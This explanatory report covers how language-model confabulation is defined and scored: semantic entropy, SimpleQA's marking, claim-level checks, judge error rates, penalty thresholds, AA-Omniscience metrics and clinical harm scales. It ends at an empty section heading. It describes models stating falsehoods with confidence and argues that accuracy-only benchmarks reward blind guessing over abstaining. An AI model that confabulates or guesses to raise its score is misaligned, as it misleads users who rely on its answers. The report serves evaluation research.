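# Scoring Language-Model Confabulation: Binary Correctness, Graded Severity and Stated Confidence

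## What counts as a confabulation and what can be recorded about it

A confabulation is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text one fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Nothing in that procedure checks the result against the world, so a model can cite a court case that never existed, with a plausible name and year. Evaluators can mark each answer right or wrong, grade how serious each error is, or score the answer together with the model's stated confidence in it. They first need to settle what counts as an error, and usage on this point is inconsistent.

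The word "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients with damaged memories who give false accounts of the past without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it broadly for AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covering false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. NIST lists "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names and notes that some commenters object to both because they attribute human characteristics to software. Much the same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", since it was first used to describe human patients.

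Most researchers call confabulation "hallucination". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use that word for a plausible falsehood. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in the broad sense, for what most of the literature calls hallucination. A "fabrication" is a confabulation about something invented, such as a nonexistent source or species. The wrong birthdays are confabulations but not fabrications, because the person and the dates are real and only the link between them is false. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed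 it at Harvard in 2005. Nobody wrote that dissertation, so the answer is a fabrication. But *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in short-answer tests, whether or not the answer includes anything invented.

### Narrower senses of the word

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By arbitrary they mean that the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, a number that determines which of several probable continuations the model produces. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect, even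 when given the same instructions.

Farquhar and colleagues narrow the word "confabulation" because, they argue, false answers that look alike come from different mechanisms and need different remedies. A model may repeat a common misconception every time because its training data contained it, produce a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so, or reason badly in a systematic way. All of these look like confabulation to a user who sees only one answer.

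The narrow sense of confabulation can be tested with a measure called semantic entropy. The evaluator samples several answers to one question (ten in the original study), groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups. This version counts all answers equally, while the main version weights them by the model's own probabilities. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of seven for G12C and three for G12D gives about 0.61, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30.

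Farquhar and colleagues ran the test on five question sets with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. Entropy over exact wordings gave 69%, and chance would give 50%. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that arbitrary errors made up a large part of those models' errors. That seems fair for models of that generation, but it is weak evidence about the mix of errors in later ones.

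The test misses any error that stays the same from run to run. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) as much, adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain-language account from the Oxford group behind the paper, says the test also misses cases where the model's training does not carry over to a new setting. The test can also flag errors the definition was meant to exclude. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Although the answers varied, they reflected a systematic weakness, because the model processes the word in chunks of several letters and counts letters badly.

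Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) nearly reversed this usage in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, although Gal co-wrote both papers. They start from a wrong answer and ask the model the question again in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If no attempt does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If the model is never right but expresses uncertainty at some point, they do not count the response as a hallucination. They chose these terms to match clinical usage, in which confabulation is associated with a memory that is absent or inaccessible.

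| What happens when the evaluator repeats and rephrases the question | Broad sense | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are sometimes right, sometimes wrong | The wrong ones are confabulations | The wrong ones are confabulations | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |
| Answers differ, all are wrong, none expresses uncertainty | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
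| The same wrong answer comes back every time | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The labels of Kim and colleagues depend on how many paraphrases the evaluator tries. An additional paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a count of confabulations in their sense is an upper limit. In practice, labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on the full set of 30.

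In *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, "confabulation" instead means fluent, plausible text that contains a subtle factual mistake, such as "RNA" where "DNA" belongs. Two published "confabulation rates" may therefore count different things. Authors who write "hallucination" are not much more consistent. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with that word in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In their small survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

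One practical advantage of the broad sense is that an evaluator can use it to score a single answer, given something to check the answer against, whereas both Oxford definitions require repeated runs before an evaluator can label an answer.

### The unit, the reference answer and abstention

An evaluator also has to choose how much text to score at a time. For short questions, the natural unit is the whole answer. Farquhar and colleagues used this unit for their trivia and biology questions, where a typical answer was one sentence. For longer text, they scored each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies automatically into 150 factual claims, and labelled each claim true or false by hand.

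Scoring whole answers can give very different results from scoring individual claims. Suppose two biographies make seven claims each, and the first contains one false claim while the second contains six. If any false claim makes the whole answer wrong, both biographies fail equally. If each claim is scored separately, the first has one error in seven and the second has six. Kalai and colleagues use the whole-answer rule in their theory, but concede that it would be natural to grade open-ended text by how many errors it contains. Scoring by claim also requires someone to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. For example, "She studied law in Vienna" could be one claim or two.

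Whatever the unit, the evaluator checks it against a reference answer, which the test treats as correct. The reference may be a fact about the world or the content of a supplied document. For example, when a model summarizes a patient's records, the records are the reference, and a statement they don't support counts as a confabulation even if it is true of the patient.

Reference answers are cruder than they look. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The reference gave only the year, 1998, while the model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, 1 October 1998. The automatic grouping treated these as different meanings, so the model looked uncertain when its answers differed only in how specific they were. OATML describes the opposite error, in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as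 the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames, although the difference mattered. Some questions have no single reference answer. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones, a mistake that can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, most simply by saying "I don't know". An abstention makes no claim about the subject of the question, so it cannot be a confabulation, but it is not a correct answer either. Hedged answers are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues put "I am not sure but maybe ..." in the same class as "I don't know", because both warn the reader. It is more useful to score them separately, because a hedged answer still makes a claim that the evaluator can check. The hedge should be recorded as low confidence.

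### Correctness, severity and stated confidence

Once a model has given an answer, an evaluator can record whether it is correct, how serious any error is, and how confident the model said it was. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is correct, expressed as a number or a word, usually because the evaluator asked for it. It differs from a confident tone, which is roughly what NIST means by confidence, and from agreement between repeated answers, which is what semantic entropy measures.

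An answer to the BSkyB question can be wrong, yet close to correct and stated with high confidence. Suppose the evaluator wants the exact day, and a model answers "2 October 1998" with a stated confidence of 90%. That answer is wrong by one day.

If the model gives the same date with 40% confidence instead of 90%, the error is just as large, but the reader has been warned. If it instead answers "2 October 1978" with 90% confidence, the answer is still marked wrong and the stated confidence is unchanged from the original example, but a reader who relies on the answer is now off by twenty years.

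Correctness can also change while the size of the error and the stated confidence stay the same. Suppose a second evaluator needs only the year. "2 October 1998" is now correct, although it is still one day off and the stated confidence is still 90%, because the evaluator chooses where to draw the line between right and wrong. If the evaluator also converts the size of the error into a severity grade, with 0 for every correct answer, correctness and severity are no longer fully independent. Incorrect answers can still range from trivial to disastrous.

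Kalai and colleagues call their own framework's division of responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because it ignores the size of an error and the degree of uncertainty.

### Calibration

A single wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show that the stated confidence was dishonest or mistaken, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. An evaluator needs many answers to check whether the stated confidence matches the share that are correct. This match is called calibration, and the usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the forecaster's average prediction matches the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement applies at every level of the forecast, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Likewise, if a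 model states 80% confidence for each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. A model can be very well calibrated and still almost always wrong, as it would be if it guessed birthdays at random and stated a confidence of 1 in 365 for each guess.

### A running example

The data below are invented. Two models, A and B, answer the same ten short factual questions. Each answer contains a single claim, so the answer and the claim are the same unit. Neither model abstains, and both state a confidence for every answer. The evaluator compares each answer with a reference and grades it 0 for correct, 1 for a near miss, 2 for a substantive error or 3 for a fabrication. If the questions were about launch dates, a near miss might give the wrong day in the right month, a substantive error might give the wrong decade, and a fabrication might describe the launch of a service that never existed.

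| Model | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Grade 0: correct | Grade 1: near miss | Grade 2: substantive error | Grade 3: fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 40% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ten answers are far too few to judge a real model, especially its calibration. The set is small so that readers can check every calculation by hand.

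## Marking answers right, wrong or not attempted

Most popular benchmarks record only whether an answer is correct, which is the simplest thing to record. The evaluator sets a reference answer for each question, decides which other wordings count as the same answer, has a person or a model mark each response against the reference, and then audits a sample of the marks. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is a convenient example because its makers documented each step and later benchmarks borrowed from it.

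### Fixing the reference and marking against it

For the SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the annotator has to ask which city or which company. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the question was kept only if their answers matched. At least one of four responses from OpenAI models also had to be wrong. This makes SimpleQA deliberately harder than ordinary use, so error rates on it are a poor guide to how often a model errs in conversation.

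Some faulty questions got through anyway. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Reading those 56 by hand, they found that the grader had erred on 15 and the annotator on 13. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce went on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, so a score much above 97% would be suspicious.

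Each response gets one of three marks. The examples below answer a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reference answer is Malia and Sasha.

| Mark | Rule | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it | Malia and Sasha, "but I'm not sure" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference anywhere, even with a hedge | Malia, Sasha and Susan |
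| Not attempted | Leaves out some or all of the reference but contradicts nothing | "I don't know" |

Hedging doesn't change whether an answer is marked right or wrong, so these marks leave out most of what a model expresses about its own uncertainty. Partial answers are an odd exception. The reply "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter counts as not attempted, so "not attempted" covers somewhat more than abstention.

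SimpleQA requires a numerical answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120,000 citations, 115,000 and 124,000 are correct and 113,000 is incorrect. "Around 100,000" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The grader's instructions also accept "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, which seems to break this rule.

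The grader is a ChatGPT model that is given the question, the reference answer and the response. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its marks, 100 each of right, wrong and not attempted, and disagreed with two. They did no formal study of the grader, but this kind of grading seems to work well for short answers that can be compared with a reference.

Even so, a grader's small error rate can matter a lot when most answers are correct. The third annotator got nearly everything right, and 15 of the 56 errors the grader recorded, more than a quarter, were the grader's own mistakes. The same should happen with a very accurate model, because as its real errors become rarer, the grader's mistakes will make up a larger share of the errors recorded against it.

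### Marking long texts claim by claim

Wei and colleagues chose short questions because a long response can contain dozens of claims, and they leave open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones. Two other methods mark long texts directly. *FActScore* (2023), by Min and colleagues, splits a text such as a biography into short statements that each carry one piece of information. It checks every statement against a chosen source, normally Wikipedia, and reports the share the source supports. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), uses a language model to split the response into claims, rewrite each so it makes sense alone, drop those irrelevant to the question, and look for evidence with Google Search.

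If the source covers every claim, the two seven-claim biographies from the earlier example score 86% (one false claim) and 14% (six false claims). But unsupported claims aren't always false, and *FActScore* counts a true detail against the model if Wikipedia omits it. Searching the web reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The share of supported claims also doesn't measure what the text leaves out. A biography that made one true claim and stopped would score 100%. In the SAFE paper's method, the evaluator therefore chooses a number *K* of true claims that a reader would want. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are supported and the number of supported claims divided by *K* (capped at 1). If *K* is 14, the better biography has six of the fourteen wanted claims, or 43%, and the harmonic mean of 86% and 43% gives it a score of 57%. Every claim still counts equally,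 however serious the mistake in it.

### How often automatic judges err

Judging an answer is much harder without a reference answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 9,852 items from six existing data sets that came with error labels. One judge was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model. The other five were decision models, which return a probability for each verdict on a fixed list instead of writing text. For factual errors, the judges received the response and any instruction that had prompted it, but no reference material.

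The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty responses that a judge flags and the share of sound responses that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. gpt-6-sol scored 82% on claims that contradict known facts, and the best decision model scored 79%. The best judges scored 82% to 83% on fabricated or unsupported claims. Three judges tied at about 83% when they also had a source document and had to find claims that conflicted with it or went beyond it.

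The two judges tied, but they made very different errors. A decision model called pplx missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. The figures for gpt-6-sol were 5.9% and 28.8%. If 200 of 1,000 responses contain an error and both judges keep to these rates, pplx flags 137 faulty responses and about 26 sound ones, while gpt-6-sol flags 188 faulty ones and about 230 sound ones. The evaluator would report a confabulation rate of 16% with pplx and 42% with gpt-6-sol, when the true rate is 20%.

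An audit should therefore report misses and false alarms separately. To correct the share of flagged responses, the evaluator can estimate both error rates from a hand-marked sample, subtract the false-alarm rate from the share, and divide the result by one minus the sum of the two rates. For pplx, this gives (0.163 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.315 − 0.032) = 0.20.

The hand-marked sample has to come from the evaluator's own material, because judges' error rates do not transfer well from one data set to another. Liu and colleagues found that all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions in a data set where GPT-4o had inserted the errors. They found no consistent gap in the other data set with both types of error, where human annotators had marked models' own mistakes.

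### Several scores from the same marks

The formula an evaluator uses to combine the marks can reverse a ranking. Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses, and *N* their total. In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

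| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | *i* / *N* | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | *n* / *N* | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Right minus wrong | (*c* − *i*) / *N* | −4 points | −51 points |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers and does worse on every other score in the table. Accuracy on attempted questions can also be misleading on its own, because a model could answer one easy question, decline the rest and score 100%. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which stays close to the smaller of the two. A model that answers one question in a hundred correctly and declines the rest gets an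 F-score of 0.02.

The F-score still encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with spotting the problem, point out that a model always raises its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% sure, but less certain guesses can raise it too. Replacing one abstention with an answer adds 1 to the denominator, 2*c* + 2*i* + *n*, whether the answer is right or wrong. It adds 2*p* to the numerator on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The expected score therefore rises whenever *p* is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 0.30, a model would gain on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

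The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, at 38.4 out of 100 against 35.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher when the percentage wrong is subtracted from the percentage right, at −7.2 points against −22.6.

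Readers can't rely on names to tell these measures apart. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark of safety knowledge in Chinese, uses SimpleQA's three marks but calls the F-score "accuracy". By that definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini would be the more accurate of the two OpenAI models.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. A model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it has no information about can expect to earn ten points, and it loses none for the 3,640 false statements.

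Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might have about which answer is correct, and they admit that the proof is trivial. They argue, more contentiously, that benchmarks rewarding guesses should produce models that guess, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. On this view, adding a few tests for confabulation would not help much, since a model that abstained sensibly would still score lower on all the main benchmarks than one that guessed.

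Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary scoring with no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but Kalai and colleagues suspect that its grading instructions may also put an honest abstention below a passable answer containing falsehoods. The sample is small, though developers cared about these benchmarks in 2025. The survey is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it can't show how strongly developers respond to it or how much confabulation would fall if the scoring changed.

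### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

The traditional remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold *t*, the evaluator sets *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

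*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

In the running example, models A and B each get six of ten answers right, so both score 6 for accuracy. Neither abstains, but the evaluator can consider how each would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold.

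| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 right: **6** | 6 right: **6** |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 right, 1 wrong: **3** | 6 right, 4 wrong: **2** |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 right, 1 wrong: **1** | 6 right, 4 wrong: **−6** |
| 0.9 | 9 | Abstains throughout: **0** | Abstains throughout: **0** |

A scores higher by withholding its five answers at 40% confidence, three of which were wrong. B gives every answer 90% confidence, so its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If A had also answered everything, both models would have scored −6 at the threshold of 0.75. In the last row, B loses no points because its 90% confidence is not above the 90% threshold, so testing at a single threshold can make an overconfident model look better than it is.

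Kalai and colleagues say a model shows behavioural calibration when it answers only the questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold. An evaluator can check for this by running the test at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. Unlike methods that score stated confidence, this check doesn't require the model to state a probability.

Their second proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, so that the model can take the penalty for errors into account. Earlier versions of the American SAT did the same for students, as did Indian entrance exams such as the JEE. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, and test it on SimpleQA with four models. They also tried a simple way of reducing confabulation,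 in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell below gives the average score per question before and after adding this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
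| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raises the scores of all four, whether or not the question states the rule. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rule also raises scores before the check is applied, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

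Kalai and colleagues also report that the check slightly raises plain accuracy when the question tells the model to make its best guess. But for that condition they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and it isn't surprising that a second attempt helps. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

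One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, and Kalai and colleagues mostly accept this. An ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, and they note that a made-up acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, but nobody can work out such a penalty for every question and every user. They reply that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is given it. One model can then be the best at every threshold, by guessing when the penalty for errors is low and abstaining when it is high. If the threshold is hidden, a trade-off between guessing and abstaining is unavoidable, and the ranking depends on which threshold the evaluator picked.

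The other objection is that real users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede more here, acknowledging that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use and could test whether a model can judge for itself how much an error would matter, although scoring this would be hard. They seem right. Stated thresholds are a good way to compare models, especially across several penalties, but a model that abstains properly when the question states a 75% threshold may still give a confident guess when someone simply asks for a date.

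### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The best-known current benchmark that penalises wrong answers is probably AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, which might favour models of the same family. The models answer without search. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

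A Gemini model marks the answers and can use a fourth mark, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail. If the reference is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct. This is a small step towards grading severity, but the boundaries are unclear. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a reference of 28. The rules for hedged answers also differ from SimpleQA's. If a reply starts with a statement of not knowing who proposed a thought experiment and then suggests two philosophers, it counts as not attempted, whereas under SimpleQA's rules it would probably be incorrect.

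With *p* now standing for the number of partially correct answers and *a* for abstentions, the benchmark's main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

This score is the number of right answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions, and it implies a confidence threshold of 0.5. At launch only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues see this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point per error, which would lower the implied threshold to one in three. The result could equally be a fair assessment of the models, most of which gave more wrong answers than right ones.

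The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), which is easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers. It is the share of a model's failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. At launch, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. It failed on 61% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, which is about 49% of the whole set.

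The website Live in the Future made this mistake with GPT-5.5. It divided the model's hallucination rate, which it gives as 86%, by the 57% accuracy that Artificial Analysis had reported, and got 1.51 confidently wrong answers for every correct one. But the two percentages can't be shares of the same questions, because they add up to 143%. If the 86% is right, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all questions. That is 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

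Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely because they use different formulas. OpenAI divides errors by all questions, which gives 26% for its gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for its o4-mini. Dividing errors by attempted answers gives 54% and 76%, and the AA-Omniscience formula gives 33% and 99%.

The AA-Omniscience rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, for a rate of 25/50, or 50%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 25/40, or 62.5%. A model that answers almost no questions correctly can still have a very low rate. Artificial Analysis at one point listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

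Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The index is now called the "net score". Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which, given its net score, means that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon ranks first because it makes so few errors, although it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than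 half of the questions correctly.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards a widely quoted general ranking, the Intelligence Index, where it is one of nine evaluations according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This partly answers the complaint that tests of confabulation are kept separate from the main scoreboards. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the weights in version 5.0 as 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for avoiding hallucination, measured by the rate above. With these weights, blind guessing no longer improves a model's score. A model with half its answers right, a quarter wrong and a quarter withheld would gain from answering another question only if it were more than about two-thirds sure.

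## Grading how serious an error is

Models A and B in the running example have the same binary score, but A makes four substantive errors, while B makes three near misses and one fabrication. A severity grade records that difference. Before grading, the evaluator has to decide what "serious" means, because people use the word in at least five senses.

### What severity can mean

| Meaning | Milder error | More serious error |
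|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | Dating a launch one day late | Dating it twenty years early |
| Amount invented | Giving the wrong year for a real article | Inventing the article, its authors and its journal |
| Specificity | Reading "about ten" from an unreadable clock | Reading "10:10" from it |
| Likely harm | Inventing the type of view in a chest X-ray report | Inventing a collapsed lung |
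| Difficulty of detection | Giving a link that leads to an error page | Adding a plausible symptom to a patient's record |

The X-ray examples come from *ReXTrust* (2024), a study of AI-written radiology reports. *ReXTrust* points out that a report that invents a collapsed lung could lead to needless emergency treatment.

Different meanings of "serious" often conflict. A launch date that is wrong by one day is close to the truth but hard to spot, while one in the wrong decade may look odd at once. A reader can expose an invented article with a quick search, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't contain what it was cited for. Writing KRAS G12D instead of G12C changes only one letter but names the wrong target for a cancer drug.

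If a scale mixes several meanings, two raters can understand an error in the same way and still grade it differently, because one may be judging harm and the other invention. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Rawte and colleagues, presents an early scale with this problem, along with a data set of 75,000 passages from 15 models. A mild error (0) has only a superficial impact, a moderate error (1) introduces fictitious or tangential facts, and an alarming error (2) adds material radically unlike the topic of the prompt. Each grade therefore depends on a different quality. An invented dose in a passage about a drug would presumably count as moderate, since it is fictitious but on topic, even if the dose could kill someone.

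The scale in the running example has a milder version of the same weakness. Grades 1 and 2 measure distance from the truth, while grade 3 marks fabrication. This is tolerable for launch dates, because a service that never existed has no true launch date to compare against. For other questions, it would be cleaner to grade distance and record fabrication separately as a yes or no.

A scale's name can also be misleading. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire about made-up sources, confident wrong answers and resistance to correction. It measures how reliable users think a model is and doesn't grade individual errors.

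### Grading by likely harm

Most severity scales in medicine grade likely harm. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used one of the simplest, with two levels. They tested different ways of getting GPT-4 to write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to compare the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. An unsupported sentence was major if it could, if left uncorrected, change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

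The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. They also found 1,712 omissions, meaning relevant statements from the consultation that the note left out, and 286 of these (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is right for a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions could still do more damage overall.

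The definition of "major" usefully leaves out how likely someone is to notice the error. Asgari and colleagues then graded major errors on a finer, five-level scale of harm, adapted from safety assessments of medical devices, and separately estimated how often each kind of error occurs. This scale combines the severity of the injury with the number of patients, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". "Major" therefore also means something different here from what it meant in the first grading. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the baseline prompts, so their favourable comparison with human note-taking needs independent confirmation.

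More recent clinical scales have more levels, and some use a language model instead of doctors to do the rating. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), language models rated the worst likely consequence of a response as mild, moderate (significant but recoverable) or severe, which included permanent loss of vision. They separately marked the diagnosis right or wrong. But the rubric treated every incorrect diagnosis as harmful, so the harm ratings partly repeat the correctness scores.

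*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) grades each error before any model repeats it, so a model's fluent or hesitant wording can't influence the rating. The researchers planted harmful recommendations in medical cases, and clinicians rated the potential harm of each one on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The researchers could then see which levels of harm the models passed on. However, this method only works for errors that the evaluator can plant.

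Average harm can be misleading. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average. That average could include a few very dangerous errors among many trivial ones, which a hospital would want to know about.

### Counting errors and weighting them

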